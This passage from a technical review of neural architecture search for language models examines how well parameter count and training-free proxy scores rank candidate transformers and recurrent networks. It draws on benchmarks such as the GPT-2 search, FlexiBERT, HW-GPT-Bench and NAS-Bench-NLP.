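Ranking these seven models by size gives a rho of only 0.54. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but size clearly misplaces GLA, another substitute for attention, which is the second largest and only the fifth best. In a separate search, Fu's team held every candidate to about 500 million parameters, so size couldn't rank them. Sixty-four processor-hours per candidate is a lot of computation for a predictor, but it makes more sense in a search like this than in one where the candidates differ mainly in size.

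### Why total count ranks worse

On the GPT-2 benchmark, the choice of count makes a large difference, as Dong and colleagues show:

| Count | Tau | Rho |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 0.582 | 0.737 |
| Non-embedding parameters | 0.847 | 0.967 |

In terms of pairs, total count gets about 79 percent right, compared with 92 percent for non-embedding count.

The reason is that the search can change the size of the embedding table without changing the layers. Transformer-XL is an especially clear example because its vocabulary in these experiments has 267,735 words. With *k* = 1, an embedding width of 512 needs a table of 137 million parameters, while a width of 128 needs only 34 million. Suppose one model has 5 million parameters in its layers and the wide table, and another has 99 million in its layers and the narrow table. Their totals are 142 million and 133 million, so total count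 ranks the first model higher, even though its layers have about one-twentieth as many parameters as the second model's.

When Javaheripi and colleagues compared architectures that differed only in *k*, the total parameter count changed a lot but perplexity hardly changed. Their results support leaving out the embedding parameters when ranking small models, regardless of whether they should be counted when allocating training compute.

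The advantage isn't universal. When the same team trained 300 BERT-type models, total count ranked them slightly better, with a rho of 0.98 against 0.96. The two counts did about equally well at ranking an existing collection of 2,000 translation models. For translation from Somali and Swahili into English, larger models tended to do worse by either count. The team suggests that these languages had too little training text for the larger models to benefit from their size.

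### Checks on training settings and shape

Using the same learning rate for every model could favour some sizes over others, so Javaheripi and colleagues tried several learning rates on 100 GPT-2 models with 2 million to 65 million total parameters and kept the best result for each model. The rho for non-embedding parameter count fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

The size of the drop is a bit odd, however. For 98 percent of the models, the best learning rate was the one already in use, so retuning should have changed only about two results. To lower rho by 0.03 in a set of 100, those two models would each have to move about 50 places. That seems unlikely, so random differences between the old and new training runs may explain part of the drop.

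The team also tested whether a model's shape could change the ranking. They fixed the non-embedding parameter count of GPT-2 models and varied the ratio of width to number of layers from about 1 (100 layers, width 112) to about 630 (2 layers, width 1,256). For a given count, perplexity always differed from the median by less than 12.8 percent. It rose noticeably only as the ratio approached 1, in models far deeper than the 16 layers the search allows. For Transformer-XL, the deviation stayed below 7 percent across ratios from 8 to 323.

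A perplexity difference of 12.8 percent corresponds to a difference of 0.12 in loss. At a loss between 3 and 4, that is 3 to 4 percent, about as large as the biggest effect of shape that Kaplan's team found. It would be enough to reverse the order of two models of similar size, but it is small compared with the effect of size across the range in the search. The test kept the number of heads at 8 and the feed-forward width at twice the model's width, so it covers only one kind of change in shape.

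### What a search can still gain

Architecture search is still useful even if size largely determines perplexity, because models with the same non-embedding parameter count differed by up to 2.8 times in latency and 5.5 times in peak memory. The search can use parameter count to hold perplexity roughly steady while optimizing the model's shape for a particular device.

The gains were largest for Transformer-XL. On the TITAN Xp, Javaheripi and colleagues found a model that matched the perplexity of the standard 16-layer version on the One Billion Word benchmark while running 2.5 times as fast and using half the memory. On the ARM processor, the best match ran 1.6 times as fast. For GPT-2, the best match on the TITAN Xp ran 1.5 times as fast. On WikiText-103, the standard GPT-2 shapes were already close to the best for an ordinary processor.

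The searched models are probably faster because they have fewer, wider layers. The standard Transformer-XL has 16 layers with a width of 512, and those layers hold roughly 50 million parameters. The searched models of about that size have only four or five layers, with a width of 960. A processor has to finish one layer before it can start the next, so a few wide layers usually run faster than many narrow ones.

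Javaheripi's team attributes the gains to letting each layer have its own dimensions. Their baseline doesn't really test this, because it keeps the width at 512 and varies only the number of layers. A uniform model with four wide layers might have achieved much of the improvement.

Fu and colleagues found a similar conflict between size and speed in larger models. They trained models with 6 to 30 layers on 100 billion tokens each and scored them on eight common-sense reasoning tests. Deeper models generally scored better for their parameter count, though the benefit levelled off. But with a limit of three seconds to generate 1,000 tokens, the best depth was only 12 layers. A designer who minimised parameters would have picked a deeper model that exceeded that limit.

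### Does the result hold for larger models?

The evidence for a rho of 0.97 or more comes from small models. The searched models had at most about 100 million parameters in their layers, and most had far fewer. Apart from the learning-rate check, the study used one training recipe for each combination of design and dataset, and it reports no repeated runs with different random seeds.

Javaheripi and colleagues ran one larger search, for models with 300 million to 500 million total parameters. They trained 20 models from its frontier on 28 billion tokens, along with OPT-350M, which Meta's researchers had designed by hand. On each of 14 language tasks, tested without worked examples, the best searched model beat OPT-350M by 0.2 to 8.6 percent. But the best of the 20 was chosen separately for each task and compared with only one hand-designed model. The result shows that the search can find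 useful models at this size, and provides little evidence of how well parameter count ranked the 20.

*HW-GPT-Bench* (Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues, 2024) is the largest later benchmark of this kind. It covers 10,000 GPT-2-style architectures sampled from each of seven search spaces, with models of up to 1.55 billion parameters. Training so many from scratch was impractical, so the researchers trained one large network per search space, called a supernet, that contains every candidate as a smaller part. Each candidate inherits its weights from the supernet, and its perplexity with those weights stands in for the result of a full training run.

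To check this shortcut, Sukthanker and colleagues trained 100 of the inherited models a little further in each of three spaces. The rankings before and after had a tau of 0.93 to 0.96. But the extra training started from the shared weights, so it doesn't show how the models would have ranked if each had trained alone. Javaheripi's team avoided supernets partly because candidates that share weights can interfere with each other and be ranked wrongly.

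The benchmark does offer an indirect test of parameter count. Sukthanker's team fitted a formula in which perplexity falls as a power of the number of layers and as a power of the width. Non-embedding count grows roughly with layers × width², so if count alone determined perplexity, the exponent for width would be about twice the exponent for layers. (This is only approximate, because the feed-forward width and the number of heads also vary.) The fitted exponents, with their minus signs left out, are:

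| Search space | Numbers of layers allowed | Exponent for layers | Exponent for width | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, wide range | 3, 6, 12 | 0.212 | 0.377 | 1.8 |
| Medium, wide range | 6, 12, 24 | 0.180 | 0.340 | 1.9 |
| Large, wide range | 9, 18, 36 | 0.166 | 0.320 | 1.9 |
| Small, narrow range | 10, 11, 12 | 0.226 | 0.371 | 1.6 |
| Medium, narrow range | 22, 23, 24 | 0.104 | 0.343 | 3.3 |
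| Large, narrow range | 34, 35, 36 | 0.073 | 0.309 | 4.2 |

In the three spaces where depth varies a lot, the ratio is close to two, as expected if parameter count is what matters. The largest model in these spaces has 774 million parameters, so this is some evidence that the pattern continues well beyond the sizes Javaheripi's team tested. In the medium and large spaces with a narrow range of depths, adding layers helps much less than parameter count implies. This probably does little harm to the ranking there, since most of the difference in size comes from width.

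Some developers of small models have stopped using low-compute predictors of quality. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for models that run on phones and laptops. Like Javaheripi's team, the company measures latency and memory on the devices themselves, including a Samsung phone. But it also trains the candidates and scores them on more than 50 internal tests of skills such as mathematics, tool use and following instructions.

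An earlier prototype from Liquid AI used perplexity to estimate a model's quality and the size of its working cache to estimate efficiency. The company found that perplexity did not reliably predict task scores, nor did cache size reliably predict speed and memory use on the device. Parameter count at best predicts perplexity, so if perplexity is a poor guide to a model's usefulness, even a perfect ranking by perplexity could lead a designer to the wrong model.

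## Why did scores designed for image networks lose to parameter count?

Training-free scores are meant to distinguish between architectures that parameter count can't separate, without training them. Researchers developed most early scores for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, and later tried the same scores on transformers.

### How to score an untrained network

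The procedure is short:

1. Build the network and give its weights random starting values.
2. Pass one small batch of data through it and, for most scores, compute gradients. A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as a weight or an input changes.
3. Turn the gradients, or the activations (the values that the network's units output), into one number.
4. Rank the candidates by that number.

Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, measured an average of 2.6 seconds per score on ordinary processors.

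Several scores come from research on pruning, which removes the least useful weights from a network. Synaptic saliency estimates how much the loss would change if a weight θ disappeared:

S(θ) = θ × ∂L/∂θ

Here ∂L/∂θ is the gradient, and multiplying it by θ gives a linear estimate of how much the loss would fall if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1, so removing it should lower the loss by about 0.1. The network's score is the sum over all its weights. *NEAR* (2024) lists four well-known scores that add up a value for every parameter in this way: snip, grasp, synflow and the gradient norm.

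*ProxyBO* (2021) gives the formulas for two of these scores, Snip and Synflow. Snip takes the absolute value of each saliency, so positive and negative values don't cancel. Synflow replaces the loss with a product of the network's weights, so it needs no data. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then adds up the products.

Synflow's definition almost guarantees that the score grows with the network. Each path uses one weight from every layer, so the saliencies within a layer add up to the total over all paths, and the score is that total times the number of layers. For example, three layers that are each a 4 × 4 matrix of weights of size 0.5 form 4⁴ = 256 paths. Each path contributes 0.5³ = 0.125, so the total is 32 and the score is 96. At a width of 8, the starting weights would normally be smaller, about 0.35, but there are 4,096 paths, so the score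 rises to 543.

Jacobian scores use gradients with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. One version, Jacobian cosine, compares these gradients for every pair of the *N* inputs in the batch:

S = 1 − (average over pairs of |cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)|^(1/20))

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input *i*. If two different images have gradients that point the same way, the network responds to them in much the same way, and training may have trouble separating them. A high score means that the gradients point in unrelated directions. For three images with cosines of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the terms are 0.97, 0.89 and 0.79, so the score is about 0.12. A related score, called nwot or NASWOT, compares which units switch on for each input.

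Attention confidence applies only to transformers. For a head *h* and a batch of *N* inputs,

A_h = (1/N) × Σ |max(Att_h(xₙ))|

and the score for the network is the average of A_h over all its heads. The idea comes from pruning trained transformers, where a head that focuses strongly on one token is supposed to matter more than one that spreads its attention. But an untrained head hasn't learned where to focus. Using the score before training assumes that the architecture alone makes some heads sharper, and that the difference still matters afterwards.

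### How the scores did on image networks

Well before anyone tried these scores on language models, simple counts often matched or beat them. In the ICLR Blog Track's *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022), Colin White and colleagues compared six scores with parameter count and operation count (the arithmetic needed to process one input). They ranked the eight methods on each of 12 tasks and averaged the ranks. Operation count came first at 4.0, and parameter count tied for third at 4.33.

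However, the average rank of eight methods is always 4.5, so even the winner was barely better than average. None of the eight methods was reliable. On one set of 1,000 networks, parameter count had a rho of 0.73 with accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. When the researchers projected the same photographs onto a sphere and retrained the networks, rho fell to zero. Parameter count and synflow ignore the data, so each ranks the networks the same way for both tasks, and no single ranking can suit both.

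Some of the scores also stopped working after one pass through the training data. The rho of a Jacobian score fell from 0.69 to −0.02, and the rho of grasp fell from 0.63 to −0.41. If these scores measured how good a network was becoming, their predictions should have improved with training.

Krishnakumar and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 13 scores on 28 tasks. (Parameter count and operation count are two of the 13.) They also measured how closely each score followed parameter count. The table gives eight of the scores, with rho averaged over the 19 tasks in their main comparison. The last two columns are ordinary linear correlations with parameter count in two search spaces:

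| Score | Average rho with accuracy | Correlation with size, NAS-Bench-101 | Correlation with size, NAS-Bench-301 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nwot (activation patterns) | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Operation count | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| jacov (Jacobian) | 0.41 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| zen-score | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| synflow | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| snip | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
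| grasp | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

(Synflow's average includes exact zeros on six tasks, where it apparently gave no usable result. Without them it is 0.42.)

Only nwot did better than operation count, and only slightly. In NAS-Bench-301, it ranked networks in nearly the same order as parameter count did. This is a little surprising because nwot isn't a sum over weights, but a larger network has more units to switch on and off, so a score can increase with size without adding up parameters.

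The correlation between accuracy and parameter count was only 0.09 in NAS-Bench-101 and 0.47 in NAS-Bench-301, so most of the scores in the table favoured large networks much more than accuracy justified.

Parameter count and operation count also differ more for image networks than for dense transformers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its number of operations also depends on the image's size at that layer. On one object-recognition task, operation count had a rho of 0.79, compared with 0.16 for parameter count.

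Scores for image networks have improved since then. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, compared 19 existing methods in four search spaces. In three of the spaces the candidates differ in structure or task, and in the fourth, NATS-SSS, they differ only in the widths of their layers. These are some of the rhos:

| Method | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-SSS (widths only) |
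| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| NASWOT | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Synflow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

AZ-NAS, which combines four measurements, does much better than parameter count where structure varies but worse where only widths do. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score reliably beats the simple counts in both kinds of space. In their own results, however, ZiCo, a score based on gradient statistics, beats parameter count in all four spaces. Their conclusion is therefore too strong, but only slightly, because ZiCo's lead is just 0.02 in the widths-only space and the parameter-count figure for TransNAS-Bench-101 comes from an earlier study.

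The widths-only space is the most relevant to language models, because a typical transformer search also keeps the sequence of parts fixed and mainly changes their dimensions. Parameter count is hardest to beat in this kind of search.

### The FlexiBERT experiment

Serianni and Kalita carried out the first broad test of these scores on transformers for language. No suitable collection of trained models existed, so they made one. They took their candidates from FlexiBERT, a search space of small BERT-type models:

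| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Width | 128 or 256 |
| Layers | 2 or 4 |
| Operation that mixes information between tokens | Self-attention, a fixed linear transform or a convolution, each in two variants |
| Heads | 2 or 4 |
| Feed-forward width | 512 or 1,024 |
| Feed-forward stacks | 1 or 3 |

The width is the same throughout a model, but each layer has its own setting for the last four choices. That gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible layers and 2 × (48² + 48⁴) = 10,621,440 architectures.

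Serianni and Kalita picked 500 of these at random and pretrained them on OpenWebText, a 38-gigabyte collection of web pages. They used ELECTRA, a method in which a small helper model replaces some of the words and the main model learns to spot the replacements. They trained each model for 100,000 steps, a tenth of the usual number for a small ELECTRA model. They chose this length after a trial with ten architectures, as a compromise between training time and final performance.

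They then trained each model further on the tasks in GLUE, a set of English tests such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and averaged its results. They left out the WNLI task because of faulty labels. The whole process took about 25 days on Google's TPU chips. The target was therefore a score for language understanding, whereas the GPT-2 benchmark uses perplexity.

The scores Serianni and Kalita tested included synaptic saliency, Jacobian cosine, activation distance and several measures of attention heads. They divided each score by the number of features it summed over. After this correction, only attention confidence had any positive correlation with the GLUE results. They give its tau as 0.27 in one place and 0.30 in another, without explaining the difference. The number of trainable parameters, which normally includes the embeddings, had a tau of 0.44.

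Random variation in the scores doesn't explain why they lost to parameter count. Serianni and Kalita recomputed them for ten architectures with ten sets of starting weights and ten batches of text, and the values hardly changed. The scores measure a stable property of each architecture, but that property apparently matters little for GLUE performance.

They suggest that parameter count dominates performance in transformer search spaces, leaving little else for the scores to predict. Nearly all of these spaces stack the same two parts, attention and feed-forward, in sequence. Search spaces for image networks usually let the connections vary as well. The connections also varied among the recurrent networks in their other experiment, where size had no correlation with loss.

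But parameter count was not very dominant, since a tau of 0.44 means that the larger of two models did worse 28 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent on the GPT-2 benchmark. Some of those reversals must be noise that no predictor could get right, because each model had only one round of further training on GLUE. The rest probably reflect real differences between architectures, which a good score should have detected. So the strength of parameter count only partly explains why the scores lost, and they were also poor at measuring anything other than size.

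### Why adding up heads measures size

All of the scores did better without the correction, which is how attention confidence reached the 0.49 that put it slightly above parameter count. Four invented models show how this can happen:

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Average confidence per head | Sum over heads | GLUE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 70 |
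| B | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 73 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 0.22 | 2.64 | 76 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 0.21 | 3.36 | 78 |

The sum ranks the four models perfectly, with a tau of 1, while the average has a tau of −0.33, which is worse than guessing. Confidence per head contributes nothing useful here, and the sum works only because better models have more heads. The sum is the number of heads times the average, and the number of heads varies by a factor of four while the average varies by only 20 percent. The same is true of a sum over weights, where the number of weights usually varies much more.

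This explanation is less certain for attention confidence than for saliency, because extra heads don't necessarily add parameters. A sum over heads follows parameter count only if larger models also have more heads. That would be true if the 500 models included many two-layer and four-layer models, as in the toy example, but 99.96 percent of the architectures in the search space have four layers, so a uniform sample would contain almost no two-layer models.

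Serianni and Kalita's evidence is that the uncorrected score and parameter count have similar plots and tau values. They don't report the correlation between the two. A plain count of heads would have been a useful baseline, since it also requires no computation on the network.

### Did a vision-transformer score have the same flaw?

Serianni and Kalita make the same criticism of a score that had seemed very successful. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Training-free Transformer Architecture Search*, designed it for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches like tokens. The score is

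S = Σ (‖∂L/∂W‖ × ‖W‖ over attention matrices) + Σ (saliency of feed-forward weights)

where ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm. This roughly measures how many independent directions a matrix uses. Zhou and colleagues included it because the outputs of stacked attention layers tend to become more and more alike, which harms performance. Their score reached a tau of 0.70, and the best of the four older scores they tested reached 0.48.

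Both parts of the formula are sums over layers, with no correction for size. Zhou's team had noticed a version of this problem. Saliency had a tau of 0.47 when they computed it only on the feed-forward parts, but 0.41 when they included attention, and they attributed the drop to many unimportant attention weights adding up. They left attention out of the saliency sum, but the remaining sums still grow with the network.

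For published models, the score can closely follow size. In the T2T-ViT family, the largest model has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and a score 18 times as high. The score ranks the models correctly within each of the three families tested, but so does parameter count.

The tau of 0.70 is harder to dismiss, because it comes from models with only 5 million to 7 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in two other size ranges:

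| Parameters | Largest possible size difference | Tau of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 7 million | 40 percent | 0.70 |
| 15 to 19 million | 27 percent | 0.62 |
| 23 to 25 million | 9 percent | 0.31 |

The score gets worse as the sizes get closer together, as it would if it mainly measured size. But performance is also harder to predict in general when the models are more alike, and a tau of 0.31 among models within 9 percent of each other is still worth something. The comparison doesn't include the tau of parameter count within each range, which would have largely settled the question. (The accuracies also came from models that inherited their weights from a supernet, not from separate training.)

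Another of their experiments suggests that the score measures more than size. In a search space based on a design called PiT, they used the score to choose models at three sizes, then trained them fully. Each was slightly smaller than a randomly chosen model but 2.9 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate at recognising images. With only one random model at each size, luck could account for some of the gap, but a score that measured only size would not be expected to pick the more accurate model all three times. Serianni and Kalita are probably right that size inflated the tau of 0.70, but size is unlikely to explain all of it.

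### Should a score be allowed to include size?

A designer who just wants the best model may not care why a score works. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of training-free methods, points out that networks with more parameters can represent more complicated functions and tend to be more accurate when trained properly. Because size helps predict performance, removing its effect from a score discards useful information.

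Krishnakumar and colleagues tested this by dividing each score by a measure of the bias plus a constant, which they adjusted to remove more or less of the bias. For synflow on CIFAR-100, the bias was towards cells (the repeated blocks of a network) with more active operations. Reducing the score's correlation with cell size from 0.57 to 0.35 raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Removing the bias almost completely lowered the correlation with accuracy to 0.64. The ideal amount of bias was the amount by which accuracy itself favours larger cells, but a designer needs some trained networks to measure that.

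So it is reasonable for a score to include size, but it must also improve on the ranking that parameter count already gives. A partial correlation measures this by asking how well the score S predicts performance P after allowing for parameter count N:

partial τ = (τ_SP − τ_SN × τ_NP) / √((1 − τ_SN²)(1 − τ_NP²))

If the uncorrected attention confidence, with its tau of 0.49, has a tau of 0.8 with parameter count, its partial tau is (0.49 − 0.8 × 0.44) / √(0.36 × 0.806) = 0.26. If the corrected version is unrelated to size, its tau of 0.30 becomes a partial tau of 0.33. The corrected version would then be the more useful one to combine with parameter count, even though it is a worse predictor than parameter count on its own. Both correlations with size are assumptions, but they show why a score's own tau can be a poor guide to how useful it is alongside parameter count.

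By the same reasoning, the uncorrected score's small lead over parameter count is mildly encouraging, because a noisy copy of parameter count should do worse than the original. But the lead is only 0.05, and chance can shift a tau by about 0.03 with 500 models. Anything the sum adds beyond parameter count might also come from the number of heads, which a designer can count without running the network.

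Combining scores has worked well for image networks. White and colleagues report a growing view of training-free scores as "weak learners", which are poor predictors alone but useful together. Krishnakumar's team gave all 13 scores to a statistical model fitted to 100 trained networks, and its predictions on CIFAR-100 had a rho of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for parameter count alone. The 13 scores included both counts, so the model could combine information about size with the other scores. But fitting the model required fully trained networks, so the combined method was no longer training-free.

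## Why does parameter count predict poorly in narrower search spaces?

How well parameter count ranks candidates depends on how much of the variation in their loss comes from size rather than other causes. It therefore tends to rank them poorly in two kinds of narrow search space. In one, the candidates are all about the same size, so size causes little variation in loss. In the other, they differ mainly in something besides size, such as how their parts connect, and those differences cause a lot of variation.

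### When the candidates are close in size

Suppose the loss follows a power law in N, plus some scatter:

ln L = a − b × ln N + ε

Here b is the scaling exponent, and ε covers everything else that makes one candidate better or worse than another of the same size. Let s be the standard deviation of ln N across the candidates, and σ the standard deviation of ε. Size then makes ln L vary by b × s. If the scatter has nothing to do with size, the total variation in ln L is √(b²s² + σ²). The correlation between size and loss, with the sign reversed so that 1 is perfect, is the first quantity divided by the second:

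r = b × s / √(b²s² + σ²)

If the sizes are spread evenly in ln N, s equals ln(largest / smallest) / √12. For a twofold range, that is 0.693 / 3.46 = 0.20. With the 2020 exponent of 0.076, size makes the loss vary by about 1.5 percent. If everything else makes it vary by 1 percent, r = 0.0152 / √(0.0152² + 0.01²) = 0.84. Other ranges give:

| Largest size ÷ smallest size | s | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
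| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.998 | 98 percent |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 94 percent |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 82 percent |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 62 percent |
| 1.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 53 percent |

These figures are illustrative, because the 1 percent is an assumption. But they show that the same law, with the same scatter around it, can produce a nearly perfect ranking in one row and an almost random one in another.

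The exponent b isn't fixed either. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained transformers with 47 million to 1.7 billion total parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. The law that Hoffmann's team used has separate terms for size and data, and it fitted the most extreme runs badly, because extra parameters helped less when there was little text. Ajroldi and colleagues got a better fit from a law that lets the two interact:

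L(N, D) = 1.03 + (23,430/N^0.491 + 4,630/D^0.350)^0.41

On models with 1.7 billion parameters, which they had left out of the fit, the typical error fell from 0.0174 to 0.0056. The slope of this law gives b for any size and amount of text. The last column again assumes a scatter of 1 percent:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | b | Correlation over a twofold range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 6 billion | 0.079 | 0.85 |
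| 100 million | 200 billion | 0.104 | 0.90 |
| 1 billion | 6 billion | 0.040 | 0.63 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.067 | 0.80 |

A range of sizes wide enough for parameter count to rank small models can be too narrow for it to rank large ones, especially if they train only briefly.

### How much of the scatter is chance?

The scatter σ combines real differences between architectures with random variation between training runs. A better predictor could account only for the differences between architectures, so if most of the scatter were random, no predictor could do much better than parameter count.

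Researchers measure the random part by training the same model several times with different seeds, the numbers that determine its starting weights and usually the order of its training text. Kaplan's team put the difference between two such runs at about 0.02, or 0.7 percent of a loss of 3. Recent measurements are much lower. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds, and the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027. That is 0.09 percent of the loss of about 3.1 that their fitted law predicts for such a model.

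Three other papers from 2026 report repeated runs while testing something else. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) varies only the starting weights of a very small model. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares designs that reuse their layers, and includes standard transformers trained with two seeds. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trains a larger model for several passes over a billion tokens, using three different samples of the text.

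| Source | Parameters | Runs | Standard deviation of loss | As a share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5 million | 5 | 0.003 | 0.13 percent |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | 5 | 0.003 | 0.09 percent |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 191 million | 2 | 0.006 | 0.24 percent |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 374 million | 2 | 0.004 | 0.17 percent |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 3 | 0.0002 to 0.003 | 0.01 to 0.11 percent |

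(Two runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation.)

Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times as much variation with higher learning rates or smaller batches. The variation is also larger for models that predict badly. After training small models with seven seeds, Porian and colleagues estimated the standard deviation at 0.002 for losses below 3 and 0.05 for losses above 7, a rise from about 0.07 percent of the loss to at most 0.7 percent. Chance therefore affects comparisons between barely trained models much more than comparisons between finished ones.

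Reducing σ from 1 percent to 0.09 percent raises the correlation over a 1.2-fold range of sizes from 0.37 to 0.98. At the lower σ, the correlation would still be 0.77 if the largest candidate were only 5 percent bigger than the smallest. So chance alone has little effect on a ranking by size unless the candidates are almost the same size.

The scatter is much larger than that. On the GPT-2 benchmark, non-embedding parameter count has a rho of 0.97 with perplexity. If each option in that search space were equally likely, ln N would have a spread of about 1.0, and the formula would give a σ of about 2 percent. This estimate is rough because it treats rho as an ordinary correlation and borrows the 2020 exponent. Even the highest figure in the table, 0.24 percent, would account for less than 2 percent of the variance, so nearly all of the scatter must come from the architectures or from how well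 the training settings suited each one.

Direct comparisons also show differences between designs that are larger than the variation between seeds. In *Loopback Transformer*, a standard transformer and a simple looped model, both with 191 million parameters, differed in loss by about 0.06, roughly ten times the standard deviation between seeds. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports perplexity gaps of 0.40 to 1.05 between two looped designs, with a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.08. However, the ranking of closely matched designs can still depend on the seed. The main design in *Loopback Transformer* beat the standard transformer at 191 million parameters with two seeds and lost to it with a third.

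Occasionally a training run goes wrong, which a standard deviation doesn't describe well. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs of the same size behaved alike, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusually poor scores on language tasks. A designer who had trained only one of those two would probably have blamed the architecture. Statistics of the models' weights could identify the bad runs, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

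### The test within size groups

In *LiteTransformerSearch*, Javaheripi and colleagues checked whether their result depended on comparing small models with large ones. They sorted 1,200 trained models into four groups by size, and parameter count still ranked the models well within each group.

The meaning of this result depends on how wide a range of parameter counts each group covered. The models listed from the team's other searches have between about 4 million and 99 million non-embedding parameters. If the 1,200 models covered the same range, four groups of equal width on a logarithmic scale would each span a factor of about 2.2.

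The formula can predict the result for such groups without assuming values for b or σ. Over all 1,200 models, non-embedding parameter count had a rho of 0.98. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, σ is about 0.2 times b × s. Cutting the range into four equal parts divides s by four and leaves σ unchanged, so σ / (b × s) rises to 0.81 and the correlation falls to 1 / √(1 + 0.81²) = 0.78.

A correlation of 0.78 is still a fairly good ranking, so the test is consistent with the formula and doesn't show that parameter count is unaffected by a restricted range. It supports using parameter count to choose between models whose sizes differ by up to a factor of two. It is much weaker evidence for models within 10 or 20 percent of each other, because a group spanning a factor of 2.2 contains many easier comparisons that raise the correlation. A designer with a fixed memory budget is usually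 choosing among models that close in size.

### Recurrent networks with free wiring

Parameter count can also fail because the candidates differ in ways that matter more than size. The clearest example for language models comes from recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. For *NAS-Bench-NLP*, Klyuchnikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2020) generated 14,322 of these networks at random and trained each to predict the next word.

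Every network stacks three copies of the same cell, the unit that combines each new word with the network's memory of earlier ones. The networks differ in the wiring inside the cell. The generator adds one operation at a time and connects it to earlier ones. It chooses from matrix multiplications, element-by-element sums and products, a blending operation and three simple nonlinear functions. A cell can have up to 24 nodes, which allows about 10^53 wirings even before counting the choice of operations. The search space includes standard cells such as the LSTM and the GRU, a similar but simpler design.

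About 23 percent of the networks built from random cells suffered numerical explosions, often because nothing in the cell limited the size of the values it passed on. Among the rest, Klyuchnikov and colleagues saw no clear correlation between parameter count and perplexity. Serianni and Kalita later removed the networks that had not finished training or that they could not score. Among the remaining 8,795, they also found no correlation between size and loss.

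A few of the networks show the pattern:

| Cell | Trainable parameters | Test perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 10.9 million | 78.5 |
| Best random cell | 9.2 million | 84.7 |
| GRU | 9.2 million | 86.1 |
| Second-best random cell | 11.0 million | 90.6 |
| Simple recurrent cell | 5.7 million | 135.1 |

The largest network in the table comes fourth. The simple cell is both the smallest and the worst, but its size can't explain most of the gap between it and the LSTM. Its loss is 12 percent higher, while under the 2020 law, having about half as many parameters would raise the loss by 5 percent. That law describes transformers, so this estimate is only a guide.

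These differences seem to be real properties of the cells. When Klyuchnikov and colleagues retrained 289 of the networks on WikiText-2, a larger and more realistic dataset, the cells that had done well on the original dataset generally did well again.

Still, the missing correlation doesn't prove that wiring matters more than size in general, partly because the networks are also close in size. Every network has a hidden size of 600, so the parameter count changes only with the number and inputs of the matrix multiplications in the cell, and the counts of the five networks above differ by less than a factor of two. If wiring makes the loss vary by 10 percent, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.15 over a twofold range, and some badly trained networks in the sample would hide even that weak correlation.

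The other reason is that the networks trained on the Penn Treebank, which has only about 1.1 million tokens. By Kaplan et al.'s rule, a transformer with 5 million non-embedding parameters needs roughly 450 million tokens to avoid overfitting. The networks had about 400 times less text, so there was little reason to expect extra parameters to help. Transformers trained on so little text might also show no benefit from size.

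The wiring itself was hard to use as a predictor. Klyuchnikov and colleagues converted each cell's diagram into a list of numbers and fitted a statistical model to half of the networks. The model was very good at predicting which cells would fail in training, but it explained only about 1 percent of the variance in the final log perplexity. When they left out the worst networks, the figure rose to 24 percent. The numbers they used to describe the diagrams may have been too crude, but the result shows that replacing parameter count with a description of the connections doesn't solve the problem by itself.

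### The hidden covariance score

Since size did not help predict performance on these networks, Serianni and Kalita needed a score that measured something else. The existing training-free scores had tau values of at most 0.28. The new score they proposed, hidden covariance, reached 0.37, so it put about 68 percent of pairs of networks in the right order.

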